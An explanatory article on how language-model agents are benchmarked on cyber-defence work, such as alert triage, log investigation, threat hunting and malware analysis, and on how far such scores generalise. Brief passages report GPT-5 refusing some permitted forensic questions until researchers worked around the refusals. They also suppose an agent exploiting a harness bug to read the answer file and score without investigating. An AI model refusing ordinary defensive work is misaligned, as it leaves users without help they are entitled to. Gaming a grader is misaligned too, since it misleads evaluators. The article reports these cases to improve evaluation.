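# Testing language models on cyber defence, and how long and how far the results hold

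## What defenders do, and what a test at one moment measures

Tests of language models on cyber defence measure how well the models do the work of people who protect computer networks. A language model is a program that reads and writes text. Security logs and computer commands are also text, so a model can in principle read the records of an attack, work out what happened and write the fix. To test this, researchers give a model the logs of a simulated break-in and ask how the intruder got in, or give it malicious software to analyse or a program with a security hole to repair. Nearly all of these exercises are snapshot evaluations, which test one version of a model, in one software setup, over a limited period. People who read the results usually care about a different version or setting, such as the version on sale now or their own network.

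### One intrusion, from the inbox to the repair

Large organisations commonly assign cyber defence to a security operations centre, or SOC. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American not-for-profit research company, defines the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. It adds that there are thousands of SOCs and no two work in quite the same way. The intrusion described next is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

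A clerk in the accounts department of a manufacturing firm gets an email about a shared invoice. A link in it leads to a copy of the firm's login page, where she types in her password. Twenty minutes later, the attacker signs in to her mailbox from abroad and sets a rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address. The week before, the same attacker had emailed one of the firm's engineers an attachment. When he opened it, it installed a program that gives the attacker remote control of his laptop. The attacker has since used the laptop to reach a file server through a software flaw that the firm had not yet patched.

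All of this leaves traces. The mail system logs the messages, the login service logs the foreign sign-in, a sensor on the laptop logs the new program, and the firewall logs its connections. Defenders call these records telemetry. There is too much of it to read, so software collects the logs in one place, checks them against rules, and produces an alert when a rule matches. At 9:31 on Monday, the clerk's account sets off an alert for a sign-in from a new country. No rule matches anything on the engineer's laptop, and such misses are not unusual. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) includes as a design principle that alerts can come late, come for harmless events, or fail to come at all.

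Somebody now has to decide whether the alert deserves attention, a step called triage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes triage as a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity and urgency. It advises against handling incidents first come, first served. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual staffing scheme, in which junior analysts do the triage and pass harder cases up, while the most experienced people hunt for threats and handle major incidents. A sign-in from abroad may only mean that an employee is travelling, but the clerk is at her desk when the analyst phones, so the analyst passes the case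 to a more senior colleague.

The investigation has to establish the sequence of events, the accounts and machines involved in each, and the root cause. The analyst does this through a series of database queries, each prompted by the previous answer. One query shows that the foreign session created a forwarding rule. To find out how the attacker got the password, the analyst searches the clerk's incoming mail from the hour before and finds the fake invoice. The case is still open at this point, although it looks closed.

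An investigator starts from an alert, whereas a threat hunter searches the telemetry without one. MITRE rates threat hunting as one of the best ways to find intruders who slip past routine detection. In the invented firm, a senior analyst wonders whether the same attacker got in anywhere else. She searches every laptop for programs that appeared in the past fortnight and contact an outside address at regular intervals. After ruling out several harmless updaters, she finds the malicious program on the engineer's laptop. She takes it apart (malware analysis) and extracts the address it contacts. That address is an indicator of compromise, a trace that defenders can look for on other machines. She searches for it and finds it on the file server.

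Containment means stopping the attack from spreading, so the team locks the clerk's account and disconnects the laptop and the server from the network. Nelson and colleagues point out that a team can learn more by delaying containment to watch the attacker, but the attacker may use the delay to break into more systems. They also warn that a superficial search for other affected machines may let an incident continue indefinitely. If the firm had stopped searching after the clerk's mailbox, it would have filed its report while the attacker was still on the file server.

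The team then repairs the damage by deleting the malicious program and the forwarding rule, changing passwords, restoring files from clean backups and patching the flaw in the server. If no patch exists, a programmer has to write one and check that it fixes the flaw without breaking the server. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

A tester can turn any one of these stages into an exercise, and most defensive benchmarks cover a single task. Cai and colleagues object that a collection of such exercises does not test incident response, because the real tasks depend on one another. In the example, the containment could only be as good as the hunt before it. Unlike the firm's analysts while they work, testers have the ground truth, a record of what the attacker really did. They keep it from the model and use it to score the model's answers.

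### ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacks

Defenders need shared names for what attackers do, and most take them from ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as Initial Access (getting in) or Exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way to achieve that aim. Both emails in the example used the technique Phishing for the tactic Initial Access, and ATT&CK has separate sub-techniques for the clerk's malicious link and the engineer's malicious attachment. Procedures are the exact details at the level below, such as the particular fake login page used here.

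MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise part of the catalogue, which covers ordinary company networks. Testers use the catalogue to describe the attacks in an exercise, and sometimes as an answer key for questions about which technique the attacker used. Such an answer key can become outdated. In April 2026 MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so a model that learned the old catalogue could be marked wrong for an answer that was correct before the change.

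### Snapshot, alias, agent and harness

A tester needs to know the snapshot, that is, the fixed and identifiable version of the model, because names like "Claude" and "GPT" each cover many versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a date in the name of each snapshot, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot. But a name without a date can also belong to a fixed snapshot, as claude-sonnet-4-6 does. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists one alias, "gpt-5.6", that routes requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol, and another, "chat-latest", that moves every month or two to whatever model ChatGPT's users currently get. If a paper gives only "chat-latest", its readers need at least the date of the test to work out which model the researchers used.

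A model on its own reads a prompt and replies once. To investigate the clerk's account, it has to work in a loop, writing a query, reading the result and writing the next query. A model working in such a loop is an agent, and the software around it is the harness, which many papers call the scaffold. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent test runs, defines an agent as a model–scaffold pair. The harness assembles the text the model sees, carries out its tool calls, checks its outputs, and controls when to retry and when to stop (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*).

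These details can decide the result of a test. Suppose the harness passes on only the first 50 rows of each query result, and the forwarding rule is in row 60. The model never sees the rule, and the test records a failure of investigation. Zhang and colleagues report a measured example from software engineering. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, while the scores of six leading models in the first harness spanned only 4.9 points. They conclude that for long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters as much as the model or more. Most of their evidence comes from coding and command-line work, so the size of the effect may be different for log analysis, though the mechanism is the same.

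A score also depends on how much of the work the harness does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a range of setups. At one end, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in slots, which raises the average score and gives different models the same score. At the other end, the model does everything, including copying out the final records, so a weak model's low score may come from bad judgement or from copying errors. In a SOC exercise, a score of 80% would mean quite different things for a model that gets the results of ten ready-made queries and for one that has to write its own.

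### What "model X scores 80%" leaves out

Here is a fuller version of that sentence, with invented details:

> Between 5 and 9 October 2026, snapshot X-2026-09-14 attempted 100 questions once each about eight simulated phishing intrusions in a single cloud network, and 80 of its answers matched the ground truth. It ran in version 2.3 of harness H, with ordinary public access and its reasoning setting on "high". It had one tool for querying logs and no web access, and for each question it could make at most 40 queries and spend at most $3.

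The conditions in this statement (snapshot, harness, tools, reasoning setting, budget, access status and date) make up the operating point, and the score applies to the whole operating point. If the cap drops from 40 queries to 15, the same snapshot may run out of budget halfway through a long investigation. Access status is easy to overlook. Since August 2026 OpenAI has offered approved defenders two tiers of access. One covers general-purpose models for work such as incident response and malware analysis. The other requires separate approval and covers specially trained models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. A researcher with an ordinary account and one with approval may both write "GPT-5.6" even though they tested different systems.

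A reader can still ask whether the same test would give 80% again, whether the result holds for later versions of the model, and whether it holds for other tasks and other places. Research methodologists have long sorted such doubts into four kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts these four kinds to trials in which people work with or without AI, and they need only small changes to fit tests of a model working alone.

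| Kind of validity | In one line | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the number more than luck, and how precise is it? | Same test again |
| Internal | Did the thing under test cause the result, or did something else? | Same test again |
| External | Does the result hold for other versions, tasks, people and networks? | Later versions; other tasks and places |
| Construct | Does the score measure the skill that the testers say it measures? | Other tasks and places |

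Luck can shift a single score by several points. Suppose the agent in the example has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the rest. Its score on 100 questions will then fall between 72 and 88 in roughly 19 runs out of 20. The true range is probably wider, because the questions are not independent. They concern only eight intrusions, and one early misreading could spoil a dozen answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

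A repeatable score can still lack internal validity. If a bug in the harness leaves the answer file where the agent can open it, the agent may score 80% every time without investigating anything. A change of model version can also threaten validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it as a threat to internal validity when the provider updates the model during a study, and as a threat to external validity when readers apply the study's findings to the model's successor.

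Rerunning a test on an old snapshot, however many times, does not measure how the model's successor would perform, and successors come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A team that tested GPT-5.6 in July and published at the end of November was reporting on a model two major releases behind.

A test result may not carry over to other tasks and places for two reasons. First, the questions may miss part of the skill. An agent that answers "which address did the attacker sign in from?" has shown that it can find a fact when asked for it, but the invented firm's worst problem was on a laptop that nobody had asked about. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure. Second, the setting may be too narrow even if the questions are good. A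 test might cover only phishing in one cloud network with tidy logs, but agents' results can differ widely from one defensive task to the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single study as information about one specific configuration. The 80% comes from eight simulated intrusions in one network, and a firm whose older machines send no logs would be outside that configuration.

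## Setting questions and guided investigations

The easiest way to test a model on defence is to write questions about a recorded attack and compare the model's answers with the ground truth. Marking takes little work, and two teams can run the same test and compare results. The drawback is that whoever wrote the questions has already done part of the investigation, and how much depends on the format.

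### Exam questions on a supplied report

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), developed for Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, contains two exams of this kind. The first tests malware analysis. The researchers ran malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The resulting report lists the processes the program started, the files it wrote and the addresses it contacted, and can run to more than 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The model receives the report and a multiple-choice question with up to ten options, several of which may be right. One of Meta's Llama models drafted the 609 questions, and security experts checked every one and edited where necessary.

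The second exam has 588 questions on 45 threat-intelligence reports, in which security companies and government agencies describe attackers and their methods. The model sees the pages as images. It may have to match an attack to ATT&CK techniques, or name a likely attacker the report does not mention.

An answer counts as correct only if the model selects every right option and no wrong one. In 2025 the tested models scored between 23% and 34% on malware and between 43% and 53% on threat intelligence, compared with about 0.63% and 1.7% for random guessing. This marking understates the models' ability. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole set right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The team therefore also publishes a score that gives partial credit when the selected options overlap with the right ones.

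Models did 5 to 10 points better on threat intelligence when they got the reports as text instead of images, so their scores depended partly on the file format. The malware scores first published in September 2025 were wrong because of a bug in the code, which a group at Microsoft found. The figures above come from the corrected version.

These scores are out of date in any case, since the models predate Claude 4 and GPT-5. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a system built for cybersecurity, gives later malware scores of 17.2% to 25.7%. It used its own setups on 478 of the 609 questions, with a transformed version of the reports, so its scores do not show that models in general have got worse.

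A good score on either exam suggests only that the model can recognise what a report shows when given the right report. Some questions may not test even that. One of the simplified samples asks which Windows function call best indicates process injection (running malicious code inside another program), and a student could answer it from a textbook without opening the report. Deason and colleagues offer their scores as a way to compare systems and advise against reading them as forecasts of accuracy in a real SOC.

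### Questions that send the agent searching

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Microsoft, put the evidence in a database and left the agent to find it.

1. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each attack copies a real one, such as a ransomware campaign from 2021. The company's monitoring filled 57 log tables with sign-ins, emails, laptop activity and the alerts that its security products raised.
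2. For each attack they drew a graph that connects every alert to the entities it names. An entity is an account, a machine, a file, an internet address or something similar. An investigation then becomes a walk through the graph, from an alert to an account, from that account to another alert, and so on.
3. They picked pairs of alerts. The first alert and two of its entities supply the background, and an entity of the second alert is the answer. A language model wrote a question to link them, and the shortest path through the graph became the reference solution. The graphs can yield 7,542 questions, and the test set has 589.
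4. The agent gets a question and the database for that attack, but no description of the tables. It has up to 25 turns to write queries in SQL, the standard database language, and sees at most 15 rows of any result.

GPT-4o marks the answers. A right answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4o checks it for intermediate findings from the reference solution. The last finding before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.4² = 0.16, and each further step back multiplies the credit by 0.4. Because wrong answers can earn partial credit, an agent with an average reward of 0.6 may have solved fewer than 60% of the questions. An agent that submits nothing gets zero, however much it found. An agent that names two addresses, one of them right, gets full credit, because the security experts the team consulted thought that narrowing the search to two would already help an analyst. The team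 checked 163 of GPT-4o's marks by hand and agreed with all of them.

One published question resembles the clerk's case. It gives a sign-in from the anonymous address 170.54.121.63 at 11:01:27 on 17 July 2024, and asks for the SID of the account involved in a suspicious inbox rule. An SID is the identifier that Windows assigns to an account. The reference solution is to find the user ID behind the sign-in, then look up that user's SID. An agent that submitted only the user ID would earn 0.4.

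GPT-4o took 16 steps. It first queried the sign-in table using a column name that does not exist, so it read the table's structure and tried again with the exact time, which returned nothing. It widened the search to the whole day and got the user ID. It then searched two email tables and found a message identifier, which led it to an alert and then to an SID. It submitted the SID, which was correct. But that alert was for a click on a malicious link, and nothing in the printed run shows GPT-4o looking at the inbox rule. It chose the SID because the value appeared several times. The marking covers only the submitted answer, so a lucky inference gets the same score as a sound one.

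Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o got 0.293. All these models date from November 2025 or earlier. Opus 4.5's average ranged from 0.491 on one attack to 0.825 on another, a wider gap than its overall lead over GPT-4o. Questions with longer reference solution paths were not reliably harder. Across the models, average reward fell from 0.347 for the shortest paths to 0.237 for paths of length five, then rose to 0.328 at length seven, perhaps because the logs contain shortcuts that the graph lacks.

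A high reward shows that an agent can explore unfamiliar logs and connect a known starting point to a fact that somebody has described. It is weaker evidence that the agent can find attacks that no detector flagged. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.459 with only the alert tables, 0.260 with alerts and raw logs together, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The questions come from the alerts, so adding the raw logs mostly made them harder to answer. The malicious program on the invented engineer's laptop set off no alert, so an agent looking for it would have only the raw logs.

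### Whole cases, and verdicts on logs

A defender needs to reconstruct the whole intrusion, and a model can get most of the facts right without doing so. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) measured both the individual facts and the full reconstruction. Its benchmark, SIABench, has 25 cases with 229 questions, adapted from websites where junior analysts train. The evidence files are recordings of network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, malicious documents and phishing emails. The agent works on a Linux machine with command-line forensic tools, can install more, and receives each case's questions one at a time. A Gemini model compares the agent's answers with ground truth that the team took from published solutions and verified in the files.

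Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the eleven models, correctly answering an average of 81.7% of the questions in a case, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and completed five cases. It initially refused some questions and the team worked around the refusals, so its scores do not reflect what an ordinary user would get. The smallest Llama model averaged 7% and completed none.

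A case has about nine questions, and missing one fails the whole case. Missing one question also tends to cause the agent to miss others. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the traffic recording cannot answer later questions about that PDF. These knock-on errors were the leading cause of failure for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, ahead of faulty commands. Among weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 62.9% of the questions, often while repeating the same command, and GPT-4o gave up on 25.8%, typically after four or five failed attempts.

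SIABench also includes 135 alerts for the agent to sort into real and false, each with a recording of the network traffic. GPT-5 was right about 98 of 100 alerts from one public dataset and 34 of 35 from another. These results seem to conflict with the main finding of *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) that models tend to mistake harmless activity for attacks.

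Their benchmark, AuditBench, uses the detailed activity logs of Windows and Linux machines. It has 51 scenarios, 15 of them harmless. The team recorded 25 in its own lab and took the other 26 from a large public dataset released by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The model has no tools. The harness cuts the logs into pieces, usually of 400 lines, and passes each piece to the model with one of four instructions:

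- decide whether an alert is real;
- find persistence, meaning anything that would let the attacker back in later;
- find lateral movement, meaning connections that could give the attacker control of another machine;
- find exfiltration.

The model returns a structured answer, and a program compares its verdicts, times, machines and file names with the ground truth.

In the alert task on the DARPA data, all five models recognised all five attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log excerpts, while GPT-5 flagged 12. Lateral movement was the hardest task. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most instances, 7 of 19, but raised 30 false alarms. The models did better on exfiltration, where GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini found both of the DARPA cases without a false alarm, though two cases are very few. The team also read the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the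 models' explanations relied heavily on names, such as "clear_logs" for a harmless scheduled task.

The published false-positive rates can make this problem look small because, for the three search tasks, the team divides false alarms by log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 34 false alarms while looking for persistence in the DARPA data, a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but an analyst would have had to check all 34 to benefit from the four correct finds.

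The two sets of triage results are compatible. GPT-5 was also among the models less likely to flag activity as malicious in AuditBench, and the tasks differ. An alert in SIABench includes the addresses and ports to examine, and the agent can run tools on the recording, whereas the models in AuditBench read long logs piece by piece. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a third setup, ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent must retrieve evidence from the surrounding telemetry before it dismisses or escalates an alert. This is closer to the situation of the analyst in the invented firm, whose Monday morning alert came without a folder of relevant files.

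### A competition with hints

Splunk, a company that makes software for searching logs, runs Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a contest for human analysts. It has published the data, questions and point values of the first edition, BOTS v1. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) turned this edition into a test for agents. It covers two attacks on the fictional Wayne Enterprises. In one, a group called Po1s0n1vy defaces the company's website, and in the other, ransomware called Cerber infects its computers. Excluding the warm-up question, there are 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total.

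The agent searches the logs with Splunk's query language and can inspect single events. It can also run code and look up files, domain names and web pages, with limits on some of these services and a filter to block published solutions. After each wrong answer it gets a hint, which reduces the points for a later correct answer. For example, if a question is worth 500 points and the first two hints deduct 50 and 100, an agent that is right on its third answer scores 350. An agent that never answers correctly scores zero. Each model attempted every question in three runs, 93 attempts in all, and the team averaged the points. The runs reported below took place in June and July 2026 with a cap of $2.10 per attempt.

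| Model | Share of points | Attempts that ended in a right answer | Tool calls, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 96.8% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 95.7% | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 97.8% | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 95.7% | 309 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 93.5% | 1,867 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning setting | 81.4% | 91.4% | 1,580 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 90.3% | 1,481 |
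| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 77.8% | 84.9% | 3,363 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 82.8% | 4,450 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ended with one more right answer than Claude Opus 4.8 but earned fewer points, because points also depend on the hints an agent uses and the value of the questions it misses. Opus 4.8's lead is also uncertain. With only 31 questions, its 95% interval runs from 82.7% to 99.5%, which includes the scores of the next four models. The DeepSeek models made the most tool calls and scored lowest in this group. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in this work depends on choosing the right searches, and doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score by less than one point. In later runs on more models, Kimi K3 scored 87.1% and GLM 4.7 Flash scored 38.4%.

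These scores depend on the test conditions. All three GPT-5.6 models did worse in a second set of runs, after OpenAI verified the team's account. Some models earned about half the points without access to the logs.

For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt also includes the answers to the earlier questions on which they depend. Each question therefore starts from correct facts, whereas in SIABench an early mistake can ruin the rest of a case. Even with these answers, GPT-5.5 scored lower on the linked questions (79.5% of the points) than on the others (89.7%), as did Opus 4.8 (93.4% and 96.3%). Still, a high score shows that an agent can take the next step in a case that somebody else has started and kept in order. The authors describe the task as follow-up analysis and distinguish it from reconstructing an incident from scratch.

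### What the question gives away

The wording of a question can give away part of the answer. Jajodia and colleagues saw this in the questions they took from training sites and rewrote many of them. One asked which address was responsible for a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. The new version first asks whether there is any evidence of a scan. GPT-4o-mini had picked the wrong address by traffic volume when given the old version, but with the new one it counted connections to each port and found the right address.

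The rewriting could also make a question harder. Another question originally asked for the full URL of the PHP file that the attacker had visited (PHP is a programming language for websites). Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the search term ".php" from the question, searched the copy of the computer's memory for it, and found the URL. The new version asked whether the attacker had visited a URL pointing to a file, without saying what kind. This time the model searched for programs and compressed archives and found nothing. These are single examples, but a question's wording could affect the result in the same way in any guided test.

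Even the neutral version of the first question mentions port scanning. All 25 cases in SIABench are real attacks, so an agent that always assumes an attack loses little. The harmless scenarios in AuditBench exposed this habit, and evaluators who leave out such scenarios will miss it.

Times and places in the question also help the agent. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a database covering 44 days instead of the period around one attack, and its average reward fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. They attribute the small drop to the questions, which tend to include the time. An agent told the minute of a sign-in can ignore the other 43 days.

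What a prompt says about grading can matter as much as the facts it provides. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) covers reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. Adding one sentence about how malware clean-up was graded raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%, but Mythos 5.1's only from 53.3% to 53.9%. Anand and colleagues found that revising the prompt for their alert task raised Llama 4 Maverick's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13. They warn against using their benchmark to rank models without trying several designs.

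The examples below, one for each team, are questions the teams might have written about the invented firm's intrusion. They show how much of the job each format removes.

| Benchmark | A question in its style | What the agent no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | Here is a sandbox report on a program from the engineer's laptop. Which of these ten statements are true? | That the laptop matters, which file to examine, and what the possible findings are |
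| ExCyTIn-Bench | The clerk's account signed in from a new country at 9:31. To which address did a suspicious inbox rule forward her mail? | That the sign-in was part of an attack, and that the attacker set a forwarding rule |
| SIABench | Here is a copy of the laptop's memory. Is there evidence that a program contacted an outside address? If so, which address? | Which machine to examine, and what kind of behaviour to look for |
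| AuditBench | Here are five minutes of the laptop's logs. List anything that would let an attacker back in. | Which machine, which five minutes, and which tactic |
| BOTS v1 | The program on the laptop contacts this address. Which server has also contacted it? | Everything up to the last search |

An agent that answered all five questions would be useful. Jajodia and colleagues defend guided questions on the ground that junior analysts also follow set procedures and answer specific questions for senior colleagues. A firm that wants a model for that role can learn a good deal from such a test. But an evaluator has to hand over the telemetry without a question to test whether an agent would search the laptops unprompted, as the firm's senior analyst did.

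## Setting open-ended hunts, live defence and software repair

Some testers give the agent telemetry without a question. The agent has to decide what to look for, and its score depends on what it finds. Tests of live defence and software repair similarly leave the agent to decide what to change. All these tests resemble a defender's job more closely than a list of questions does, but they are harder to mark because the tester has to define success for work that can succeed in many ways.

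### A hunt through 100,000 log records

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested whether agents can find an intruder in Windows logs without being told where to look.

1. The attacks come from the OTRF Security-Datasets, a public collection of logs that researchers recorded while attacking Windows machines. The team took 106 attack procedures, which cover 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques.
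2. A simulator turns the recordings into campaigns. It moves events to new times and renames the entities, including machines and internet addresses, so that a model cannot answer from a recording it met in training. The simulator is deterministic, which means that every model can face exactly the same campaign.
3. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and searches it in SQL. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives a limit of 50 queries per hunt. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks*, the agent sees only ten records at a time.
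4. The agent flags the exact timestamp of each event it considers malicious. A program compares these flags with a ground truth derived from Sigma rules. Sigma is an open format in which defenders write and share rules for spotting attacks in logs.

Five models attempted 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all. Chona and colleagues set a pass mark of 50% recall (the share of malicious items the agent finds) on every ATT&CK tactic, which they called the minimum for letting a model work unsupervised in a SOC. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. The researchers conclude that current models are poorly suited to open-ended threat hunting.

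Whether 3.8% supports that conclusion depends partly on the query limit. The agent can see at most 500 records, because it gets fifty queries that return ten records each. The Indian Express reports that Opus 4.6 saw 159 malicious events in an average run and flagged 113 of them. If 113 events were about 4% of the total, a typical campaign contained between 2,500 and 3,000 malicious events. Even if every record the agent saw was a different malicious event and it flagged them all, it would have found only 17% to 20% of the total, so 3.8% is not as low as it looks against 100%. This ceiling is a rough estimate, because an agent might exceed it by packing many timestamps into one row, if the harness allows it.

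The same figures suggest that Opus 4.6 chose its searches fairly well. Only 1% to 5% of the records in the logs were malicious, compared with about a third (159 out of 500) of the records it could have looked at.

Press coverage also gives a far higher score for the same model. Simbian, the company where all three authors work, announced that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) gives 63% for the model's best tactic, Resource Development, and 25% for Collection. Black Hat MEA prints a "coverage score" of 0.46 next to a figure of 4.49% for the flags found. The two scores probably measure different things. One step of an attack, such as stealing stored passwords, can leave hundreds of log records. An agent that flags three of them has noticed the step but missed nearly all of its events. A coverage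 score that gives credit for noticing the step would explain the gap.

A hunter mostly needs to notice the step. In the invented firm, the senior analyst needed only a few regular connections from the engineer's laptop to become suspicious, and a list of all 400 would have added little. By that standard, 46% is more informative than 3.8%, which makes the model look worse than it was.

Another problem is that the test uses detection rules to label events as malicious, even though people hunt for threats because rules miss some attacks. Suppose the invented firm had built an answer key from its own rules. No rule matched anything on the engineer's laptop, so the key would have omitted the malicious program, and an agent that flagged it would have got no credit. The key would also have listed any harmless event that matched a broad rule as an attack. Unless the team corrected many of its labels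 by hand, a simple script that ran the same Sigma rules over the logs would score close to 100%. The test therefore measures how well a model can rediscover, with a few dozen queries, what known rules would find automatically.

The pass mark is also odd. An agent with 95% recall on twelve tactics and 45% on the thirteenth would fail, while one with 50% on all thirteen would pass, though most firms would prefer the first. It would help to know how experienced human hunters do with 50 queries and ten records at a time. If they also miss the pass mark, we would learn little about language models when one fails.

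Some of the evidence against the models still holds. Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only around 2% and often stopped early because the agent treated the task as finished. The query limit doesn't explain those early stops, since the agents still had queries left. Opus 4.6 also failed to flag 46 malicious events that it had retrieved. The agents ran in what Simbian describes as a simple ReAct loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and a harness that prompted them to continue might have helped. The results support a narrower claim than "poorly suited to threat hunting". In a basic harness, with 50 short looks at the logs, these models left most of the rule-matching events unflagged, and some of them stopped too soon.

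Simbian sells AI agents for SOCs, and its announcement recommends the kind of product it sells. The company says that models need a "sophisticated harness" and that it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks, but it does not define accuracy. In the benchmark's own logs, a program that never flagged anything would be right about at least 95% of the records. In August 2026 Simbian launched a threat-hunting agent. Help Net Security's *Simbian adds AI threat hunting agent to expand autonomous SecOps platform* (2026) covered the launch and included a promise of "superhuman results". Simbian gains when models look weak on their own, although this does not make its measurements wrong.

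Anyone citing the benchmark should say which version they mean. The paper's abstract lists five models, while the press release gives the total as 11. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* mentions two that are not in the abstract, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek 3.2. The number of runs is 859 in one article and more than 880 in another. Ambuj Kumar, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, told The Indian Express that the best model found 44 or 45 flags out of 100, and told MSSP Alert that it scored 4.49%.

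### Giving credit for enough evidence

*APTInvestBench*, a later benchmark, does not require the agent to find every event. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports of real intrusions and mixed them into ordinary activity, so that attack records make up less than 0.07% of the logs. The agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless background activity, without knowing which is which. It then searches freely and writes a report that cites individual log records.

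An agent gets credit for each of the attacker's actions that it proves, using any set of records that is sufficient together. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, and another that process 4312 was a particular program. Together they prove that the program created the file, but neither does alone. With complete logs, 70.1% of the provable actions need at least two records, and 63.4% have more than one sufficient set. If the scoring required one fixed list of records, an agent that proved the same action with different records would lose credit.

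On average across eleven models, agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that could be proved from the logs, but cited enough of it in their reports for only 25.0%. These averages come mainly from ten of the 56 attacks. Retrieval is also a generous measure, because a record counts if it appears in a query result, whether or not the agent recognised it as proof.

These percentages are not comparable with Simbian's because the attacks, limits and starting leads all differ. They do suggest that whether an agent is good enough depends on the job. An agent that reports a quarter of an intruder's actions cannot replace a hunter, but it could still be worth running alongside one, particularly if the hunter also checks the records that the agent retrieved but did not report.

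Testers can drop the list of log records altogether. In *SecRespond* (2026), the agent gets a disk copy from a cloud computer that an attacker has broken into, along with alerts and scan findings from a security product, and writes an incident report. A language model then grades the report against a list of checkpoints. The agent can investigate however it chooses, but someone still has to decide in advance which findings matter.

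### Real tools on a staged intrusion

Defenders have to act as well as read logs. Elastic, which sells software for SOCs, built a test of the models customers can use to run its security agent. A simulator fills a working Elastic system with traces of an intrusion on one Windows machine, where a harmless-looking program called BluetoothService.exe loads a malicious file. The system also contains threat-intelligence documents and an on-call schedule.

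The same agent then works through 21 prompts with each model, covering seven kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. An easy prompt contains an alert and a question about what is going on. A hard one contains a complaint about "noise" on the machine and a question about whether the threat is real or a false positive. The tools have real effects, so the agent can actually open a case or start a Slack channel for the incident. The harness archives the channel afterwards.

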